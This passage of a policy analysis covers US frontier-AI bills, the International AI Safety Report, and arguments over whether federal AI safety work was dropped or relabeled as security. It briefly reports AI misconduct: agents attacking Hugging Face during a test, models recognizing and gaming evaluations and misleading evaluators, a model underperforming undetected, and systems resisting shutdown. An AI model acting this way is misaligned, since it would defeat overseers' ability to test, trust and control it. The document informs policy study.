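The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it. It counts the revenue and spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

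| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risks from internal use; register |
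| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The spending test would cover some companies that earn less than $500 million a year and so cannot be fined under SB 53. A startup that spent billions on training before it sold anything would still be in the lowest tier, because it must meet both tests to count as large.

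The Under Secretary could raise all of these thresholds but could not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. That is a serious flaw in a bill meant to last, because algorithms have become more efficient every year.

### Incident reports and audits

A developer of any size would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would be much like the states' rules. The theft of a model's weights or any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

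The fines could also be much larger than under state laws. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could face a fine of up to $30 million. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the government fine small developers.

The federal bill's annual compliance audit of large developers closely follows the Illinois law. But under the federal bill, the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, so a company would have less freedom to write a framework that requires little and then comply with it.

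For very large developers, an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary would also have to judge whether the safeguards themselves are adequate. It would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to say how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have a week to say whether it considered the plan adequate.

The House text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so on a simple reading it would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that. Many people would reject that risk for almost any benefit. The test also favors the most useful models, which are often the most dangerous, and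 nobody can estimate the probabilities with much confidence.

The bill itself does not require a company to follow an IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some of them mandatory. The main pressure would come from publicity, because the company would have to post a summary and a redacted copy of each report. An IVO would also have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

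An IVO would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. That gives it a reason to be strict. But the bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it makes losing the license almost the only penalty a careless IVO would face.

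Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO. The bill authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

### The emergency order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model, a power that no federal official clearly has today. The process would have four steps.

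1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time for that.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the company the evidence and justify the order.
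4. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the current facts.

The government could thus stop a model for 135 days without a renewal. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that defied the order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

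The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm need not be close. A court might still give the word "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional.

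That gives one political appointee a great deal of discretion. The Secretary would choose the Under Secretary and would have to consult them, but could ignore their advice. Under the Romney bill, by contrast, the Senate would have had to confirm the official who could forbid a release.

Section 8 would also limit the government. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through that section. A company could sue over any other attempt. When Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, it published no technical evidence and gave the company no hearing or fixed end date. The FRONTIER Act would have given the company both a hearing and an end date. But Commerce based the cutoff on export law and the fear of foreign spies, and a future administration could try to avoid Section 8 by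 citing the same grounds.

### A statute for the testing center

The AI Security and Innovation Act is much more modest. It would write the Commerce center's voluntary testing into law and state that the director has no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

The main benefit would be stability. Transformer argued that a statute would protect the center from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. The bill would also give the center a seat in any White House process on AI policy and let it send its assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026 officials had largely ignored the center. They could still disregard its advice under the bill, but it would be harder to say that it had not been consulted.

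The bill's weak point is its funding. The June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million for the center, while this bill authorizes $20 million a year. Some committee members tried to raise the figure, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman said the funding should perhaps be even higher than those members proposed. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and for fiscal 2026 it gave the center half of what the bill would authorize.

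The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, which would help it compete with AI companies for talent. The whole law would expire after five years.

Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The bill only allows the Secretary of Commerce to study a move within Commerce.

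The most troubling clause limits what the government may do with the results. Information that a developer gives the center could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activity. Developers would have less reason to withhold information from the testers. But if the center learned from a company's own files that a model was extremely dangerous, the clause might prevent the Secretary from using those files to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte sponsored both bills, and Congress would need to reconcile them before passing both.

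### What the security framing changed

Lawmakers who oversee commerce and technology still have the most say over these bills, even though the bills are written in the language of security. None went to the committees that handle defense or intelligence. Both Senate bills went to the Commerce Committee. In the House, the bill on the center went to the Science Committee, and the FRONTIER Act went to both that committee and Energy and Commerce.

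The national security framing may have helped win over Republicans. Babin defended the center's bill as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and maintain American leadership, and five of its seven co-sponsors were Republicans, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. Rep. Jay Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to his office. By mid-November that bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

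However, Hawley put his name to a bill that openly included civil liberties and jobs. According to LegiScan, the Cantwell-Young bill also cleared its committee in July 2024, when the center still had "Safety" in its name. So a bill to make voluntary testing permanent could advance under either label. The three bills that would have imposed duties on developers all stalled, regardless of label. This suggests that members of Congress care more about whether a bill's measures are voluntary or mandatory than whether they are labeled safety or security, though four or five bills are too few to be sure.

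The framing affects secrecy more clearly. The center's director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, even if the developer agreed to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn for weeks why a model had disappeared, although Congress would find out within three days. A developer could also delay its transparency report if it released a model only to partners bound to secrecy for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary got a copy. That exception could cover restricted releases like those of Anthropic's Mythos models.

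The security framing also leaves out some harms. Of the four bills, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses discrimination, privacy or jobs. The FRONTIER Act uses the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as SB 53, so many smaller harms would not qualify, even if together they did as much damage.

Some safety advocates think the sponsors conceded too much. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft for covering catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it "falls short" of what is needed to keep Americans safe, according to Roll Call. He objected most to its limits on state laws, which the sponsors have since narrowed. The July bill's federal duties are still the strongest of the four bills in most respects, but it lacks the government review before release that the Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills included.

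### After the midterms

Arguments for safety have become more open since the attack on Hugging Face and the November election. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not yet endorsed, would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement. The July bill does not mention this process, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, although OpenAI and Anthropic both track it in their safety frameworks. The change would fill an important gap, because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to test for every other danger.

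The new House caucus on AI puts "Safety" first in its name, and one of its three co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is a Republican. It plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban could cover existing models if meeting one criterion is enough, but it might come too late if a model must meet all of them, because nobody could be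 sure of switching such a model off.

Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. It is narrower than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because that act's emergency order could come before any harm. The two ideas fit together well, since an emergency order is of little use if the company has no technical means of obeying it. Lieu's bill also shows that lawmakers who argue openly for safety may still want a security agency in charge.

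Representative Ro Khanna, also of California, reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who released an unauthorized system or disabled its technical safeguards could face criminal penalties. A milder proposal from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would ban software designed to get around models' safety controls and have NIST lead the testing of models.

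Even with large majorities, Democrats cannot pass these bills alone. If all 56 of their senators voted for one, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump has opposed binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but a veto override is not, unless the bill is weak or another shocking incident occurs. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, he argues that Congress should meanwhile attach popular measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defense act. He would start with proper funding for the Commerce center. In late 2026, the push to use the defense act focused on chip exports instead.

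Wiblin's larger complaint is that the measures Congress could pass over Trump's objections would not slow the race between developers. That is true of most of the FRONTIER Act. Its reports and audits could make a dangerous model easier to recognize, but only an emergency order would stop one. Until then, a careful company would still have to compete with less careful ones.

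## The International AI Safety Report

Members of Congress disagree about what to require of AI developers partly because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. Governments created the International AI Safety Report to give policymakers a common account of that danger. It summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The US government backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, published in February 2026.

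### How the report is made

At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* listed China and the United States among the countries that had mandated the report.

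Britain published the working rules in February 2024 and took the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as a model. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating country can nominate one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice per edition. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides. A member who still objects cannot remove a finding but can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

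More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, civil society organizations and companies. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all have an interest in how the report describes their products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

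The rules also forbid policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with opposite views on regulation to sit on the same panel, but it lets a government praise the report without acting on it.

Most of the staff who organize the report work for Britain. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) places the secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, so the British government evidently pays for at least that part. The second edition lists nine people from the institute and five from Mila, an AI research center in Quebec. It is unclear who pays for Mila's share. In January 2025, Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found it a long-term international home, and it was still at the institute a year later. Since the report does not depend on American staff, the change of policy in Washington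 could not shut it down.

### Two editions and two updates

Bengio presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed on January 29, 2025, and the second on February 3, 2026. Between the two editions, his team published two shorter "Key Updates". The first, on October 15, 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, on November 25, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

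Both full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition included. It still includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions. The remaining systemic risks are damage to the labor market and to people's ability to make their own decisions.

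| Subject | First report, January 2025 | Update, October 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems increasingly able to work as agents | Systems succeed half the time on some coding tasks that take a person over two hours | Agents reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour |
| Safeguards | Many challenges remain | Several developers add protections against help with weapons | Harder to get around, but rephrasing a request sometimes still works |
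| Testing | Hard to establish reliably what models can do | A few laboratory studies find models that recognize tests | Models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them |

The October and February coding figures use different standards, so the apparent decline between them does not mean agents got worse. An agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task may be reliable only on much shorter ones. By the February measure, agents had improved since a year earlier, when they could handle only tasks of under 10 minutes.

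In earlier years developers had improved models mainly by making them larger. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), attributed much of the recent progress to two other methods: rewarding a model for correct solutions after its initial training, and letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. The state laws that define a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it do not count the computing power it uses to answer, so a company could make a model considerably more capable by the second method without bringing it any closer to the legal threshold.

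The International AI Safety Report presented test scores with caveats. In October it noted that the best models solved over 60 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from almost none at the start of 2024. It also cited an analysis that found up to 35 percent word-for-word overlap between models' output and the test problems, a sign that models had memorized some of them. On another coding test, designed to avoid this problem, the top model solved 53 percent of the medium tasks and none of the hard ones.

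The International AI Safety Report became more pessimistic about testing between October and February. In October it described a "small number of studies" in which models recognized that they were being tested and misled the evaluators, but stressed that the evidence came mostly from laboratories. By February it judged that such behavior had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected later confirmed that concern.

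On biological weapons, the second edition recorded the safeguards that developers added in 2025 but did not settle how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders attackers. On cyberattacks, it cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It also presented four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to sharp acceleration.

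### Washington leaves the panel

In July 2025, half a year after President Trump took office, the United States was still on the advisory panel. The member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the US nominee. The October update still counted 30 countries. The second edition names 29, and a comparison of the two lists shows that only the United States is missing, while China remains.

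Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected partly to the word "safety". In March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. But the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so the decision may have had little to do with AI.

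The practical loss is fairly small. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped write or advise on the second edition, and the leading American developers reviewed it. But panel members are supposed to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and nobody in the US government now has that job. The federal officials who write cyber benchmarks and chip rules can still read the report, but no colleague has an official reason to show it to them.

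US participation in the report counts as lapsed. The report itself counts as narrowed, by the same standard applied to Commerce's testing center, because its second edition covers fewer risks. Washington does not appear to have caused that change. Bengio said his team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

### The summits broadened while the report narrowed

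The meetings that produced the report gave safety less prominence over time. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", and its declaration stressed the risks of frontier models. The Seoul summit reaffirmed the commitment to safety but added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. France called its February 2025 meeting the "AI Action Summit", and India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

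In Paris, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing" over safety, governments negotiated a statement that listed safety alongside making AI inclusive, open, ethical and sustainable (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*). The United States and Britain, the report's sponsor, both refused to sign. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" (Taipei Times, 2025). Britain wanted more substance, so it would be a mistake to count both refusals as rejections of safety.

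India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second edition that for his country and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. That is a reasonable priority for countries where, by the report's estimate, fewer than 10 percent of people may use AI. It also leaves less time at a summit to discuss the dangers that the Bletchley summit focused on.

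The report kept its original subject partly because its chair, rather than the summit's host, controls its scope. Its title also kept the word "Safety" after the British institute that runs the secretariat replaced it with "Security" in its own name.

Much of the wider agenda has gone to the United Nations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, covering seven areas, including human rights, education, the economy and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* noted that the findings informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, which should help the panel and the International AI Safety Report divide the work.

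The UN panel could also make the older report harder to justify. Both cover security risks and the management of AI, and governments may not want to keep nominating experts to two bodies. The case for keeping both is that a narrower report can go deeper into frontier risks than one that also covers agriculture and culture.

Some subjects may still be left out. Bengio worries that people overlook how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second edition of his report has no section on either risk.

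### What governments and companies do with it

The most visible official uses of the report circulate its findings without committing a government to act on them. The UK government sent the first edition to Chi Onwurah, the member of Parliament who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and predicted that it would become "an important resource for policymakers worldwide". The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarizes the second edition and names the Australians who contributed.

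The International AI Safety Report has no legal force, and its findings would not trigger any action under the main American measures, including California's SB 53, Executive Order 14409 and the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little public evidence that the report has led a developer to run a test or delay a release.

The report's influence, if any, is probably indirect. A legislator can check whether outside experts agree with a company's account of its model by consulting the report, which the company reviewed but could not control. The second edition also records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into law. The report did not bring about these changes, but a state drafting a bill can cite it to show that its requirements are not unusual.

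The ban on recommendations limits this influence, and the report's approach to safety may limit it too. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, objected that the report focused mainly on technical ways of reducing risk. The paper also pointed out that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. A model can always do exactly what its user asks and still cause harm if the hospital or power company using it has poor procedures. The second edition partly addresses this objection with sections on institutional problems and on helping society withstand AI accidents and attacks.

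### Too slow for the technology?

The International AI Safety Report needs more than 100 experts and a panel of government nominees, so it will always lag behind the companies it describes. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025, which was at least seven months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The International AI Safety Report had concluded in February that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The attack does not strictly contradict this, since OpenAI could still stop its agents. But an official who relied on that conclusion in July would have been badly prepared for agents that attacked another company during a test. The same edition's warning about models exploiting loopholes in evaluations was a much better guide.

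In the opening of the October update, Bengio's team acknowledged that the field moves too quickly for "a single yearly publication", and it offers the updates as its answer. The updates did help policymakers learn of developments sooner. Almost four months before the second edition appeared, the October update described models that recognize tests and explained the change in training methods that had driven progress since January.

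The timing of the updates was less impressive. The first came eight and a half months after the first edition, and the second only ten weeks before the next full report. An official who wanted current evidence in the summer of 2025 had to rely on the January edition. Updates every three months would answer the criticism better, but they would give the panel and the outside reviewers less time to catch mistakes.

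Speed also conflicts with the purpose of a consensus report. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose bad rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Having experts from 29 countries comment on a draft adds to the wait. That delay is acceptable for slow decisions, such as how to define a frontier model in a law or which research to fund, but not for decisions about a particular model. When GPT-6 Astra was released, only government testers with access to the model could have given officials an independent assessment in time.

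## Lost, relabeled or narrowed: the arguments

Washington's withdrawal from the International AI Safety Report is consistent with more than one account of what happened to US safety policy. Some scholars think the effort lost momentum. Other observers think officials kept most of the work and relabeled it, or kept the parts that concern national security and dropped the rest. A few people who follow Congress think the alarms of 2026 mattered most, which would mean that the measures already in place had little effect.

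These accounts can each be partly true, since a government can rename one program and abolish another. But each implies a different course of events after January 2025, so the record can provide evidence against any of them.

### The case that momentum was lost

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how leading AI executives talk, argues that the Paris summit of February 2025 cemented a move from "a predominantly safety-based agenda" to one focused on action and faster innovation. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a similar break in US policy, contrasting the plan's reliance on the private sector with the safeguards and government-wide coordination in Biden's order.

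*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers one reason lost duties would be hard to bring back. It says that when policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". How much testing to require is ordinarily a policy question with several reasonable answers, but once the country's survival seems to depend on winning, any requirement that slows a company down looks dangerous. Companies argue this way too. In its comments on the planned Action Plan, Amazon wrote that "technological dynamism and open markets" served both the economy and national security.

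If this is right, binding federal duties should end and not return while officials talk about a race, and companies should feel freer to weaken their promises. Much of that happened. The federal reporting duty lapsed, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although it blamed careless competitors in general, not China.

The events of June 2026 are harder to explain. The Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models, the most forceful federal intervention of the period. That month, Trump wrote in Order 14409 that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". So national security can also be an argument for regulation, not only against it. Those who think momentum was lost can reply that the restrictions lasted 18 days and left no general duty in place.

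Talk of national rivalry also predates the turn to competitiveness. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found what it calls AI nationalism, which ties the technology to American innovation, business and democracy and leaves little room for criticism. Biden's reporting duty came into force during those hearings. Talk of rivalry therefore coexisted with a binding duty for a time, and the change of president probably did more to end the duty than any change in how people talked.

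### The case that officials changed the words

Kara Frederick, who has run the Heritage Foundation's technology policy center and is now a special assistant to Trump, said in 2024 that "AI safety" had become a poisoned term. But she also said that a "Wild West" approach had not worked elsewhere in technology, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). An official who believed both things would have a motive to keep some guardrails under another name.

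The Action Plan looks like the work of such officials. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, discusses it under the heading "AI Safety By Another Name?" The phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, but Steptoe found sections on AI control, interpretability, model evaluation and weapons risks, all subjects familiar to safety researchers. Whitford (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, saw "a certain continuity between the administrations" in studying and testing advanced models, despite Trump's attacks on Biden's "crazy rules". The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the plan in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* and also thought it took the risks seriously, especially those to national security.

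*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) extends the argument back to Trump's first term, noting that chip export controls began in 2020 and that Biden expanded them four times. It argues that the notable change in early 2025 was in framing, as the new administration avoided the word "safety".

All these judgments date from 2025 and rest mostly on what officials had announced. More useful evidence about practice came in the summer of 2026, when two people familiar with the Commerce Department's testing center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration.

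More than the center's label changed, though. It lost its work on discrimination and privacy, and in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing assessments. The relabeling argument fits the continued testing for national security dangers, but it does not explain the other changes.

A more basic objection is that the surviving tests were never a good measure of safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts them with the older practice of safety engineering in defense and critical infrastructure, which assesses whether a particular system will perform dependably in the setting where people will rely on it. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which is little help in judging whether a power plant or an army can rely on it. On this view, the continued use of capability tests is weak evidence that safety survived.

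### The case that security displaced the rest of safety

The most cautious official statement of the narrowing thesis comes from the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes policy for members of both parties. In July 2026 it described Order 14409 as continuing "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. It gave building human values into AI as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. But it also said that the order broadly continued the federal preference for voluntary evaluations.

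The words "safety" and "security" have different histories. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces contemporary safety research to work on preventing accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by a system. Security means protection against people who intend harm. If officials moved from safety to security, work on threats from criminals, spies and terrorists should have survived, while work on models that misbehave on their own should have shrunk.

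Many people use "safety" to cover both accidents and deliberate misuse, as the International AI Safety Report does. A government that starts calling its tests for bioweapons risk "security" may not have changed the tests at all. To show that policy has narrowed, a critic has to identify a danger that officials stopped addressing.

Oduro (2025) of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, wrote in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that over a decade the field's stated aim had gone from "ethical to trustworthy to responsible to safe to secure", with bias and discrimination receiving less attention along the way. She argued that governments now direct research toward dangers to the state and away from harms that are already well documented. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who criticized the secrecy around model safety, saw the same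 priorities in the choice of Jay Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, for the Super Intelligence Force, according to AP.

Oduro's best example comes from the Biden years. When NIST began planning the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked that every group's work include civil society's concerns. Instead, the proposed group became one on "Safety & Security". Britain dropped bias from its own institute's work in early 2025, under a Labour government. So the narrowing began before the American turn and was not unique to Trump, even if his administration took it further.

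A focus on security can help or harm safety, depending on the danger. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes cases where a country protects others by protecting itself. If the United States makes developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, people everywhere are safer. If it makes them guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that sees AI mainly as a way to beat a rival has a reason to build faster, take less care and avoid agreements. The argument also does not extend to discrimination or privacy, because neither fits naturally into a policy aimed at foreign enemies.

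The neglected subjects may also return. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for bills on civil rights and workers' welfare as well as frontier safety. If Congress passed them, the narrowing would prove to be one administration's policy.

### The case that the 2026 alarms did the work

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy is a series of "punctuated equilibria", a phrase he credited to Caleb Watney of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In his account, little changes for a long time, until models improve, something frightening happens and lawmakers act in a short burst.

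Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who quit with a warning about the dangers of AI, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. AP also reports that a series of Trump's policy changes came after the resignation, but that timing doesn't prove the resignation caused them. Wiblin's claim is an informed observer's judgment and isn't based on a study of how members of Congress changed their minds.

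The strongest evidence for this account is that federal testers had little say when the government finally acted on Anthropic's models in June. If the existing measures had mattered, the people who ran them should have shaped that decision.

Some measures moved ahead without a shock, however. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their biological safeguards earlier that year. The federal swing back also began with alarm over what Claude Mythos Preview could do, not over anything it had done. Capability testing exists to reveal such dangers before anyone is hurt, so that alarm does not prove that testing is unimportant.

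Bullock's and Wiblin's arguments are compatible with the old measures being useful. Wiblin wants people to draft careful legislation now, because after a disaster the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater and there would be little time to think. By the same logic, a small testing office or a state reporting law may do little in a quiet year but still determine what a government can do in a crisis.

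### What official vocabulary shows

Scholars call it securitization when an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, which can then justify exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for it in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They coded passages by theme and distinguished threat language, in which speakers name an enemy and demand urgent action, from risk language, in which they look for underlying causes of harm and favor prevention and ordinary regulation.

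Biden's Executive Order 14110 was mostly written in risk language. Regulation accounted for 20.32 percent of its coded passages and militarization for 1.60 percent, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, militarization was about three times as common as regulation, at 10.67 percent compared with 3.34 percent.

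Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells called the evidence inconclusive on whether this reflects a difference between Biden and Trump, though most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term. One of Trump's orders from 2020 leans toward risk language, and a national security commission would write about enemies under any president. The texts in their study also predate the 2025 turn, so they provide only a baseline for measuring it.

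In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used a computer to analyze official texts from 2023 to 2025. They counted how often pairs of terms appeared within 15 words of each other and scored each pair by how far this exceeded chance. A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the American texts, the closest neighbors of "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). "Security" was not among the top five, although it came second in the European Union's texts. American officials thus tended to write about safety as an engineering quality that a system has to some degree. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, so a shift like Washington's would be hard to see in the vocabulary.

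Guo and Zhang pooled texts from before and after January 2025, so their results cannot show a change between administrations either, but they do suggest what to look for. Privacy, rights, employment and education were all prominent in the American texts. Those terms should have become rarer after Trump took office if the narrowing thesis is right. If officials only relabeled the work, "robustness" and "reliability" should have stayed in use longer than "safety".

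A later document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, fits the second pattern. Trump signed the memorandum, which covers the use of AI by national security agencies, on June 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that the systems these agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Reliable" and "robust" match the nearest neighbors of "safety" in Guo and Zhang's results, and the requirement doesn't use the word "safety". One sentence proves little about federal language in general, but relabeling would produce this kind of substitution.

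### Where loss of control remains

The other two words in that requirement, "steerable" and "controllable", bear on the narrowing thesis because they concern loss of control. Among the catastrophic dangers, loss of control is the hardest test of that thesis, because a model could escape its developer's control without the involvement of a criminal or a foreign power.

| Federal document | Treatment of loss of control | Who has to act |
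|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | Named evasion of human control as a serious risk | Developers, by reporting to the government |
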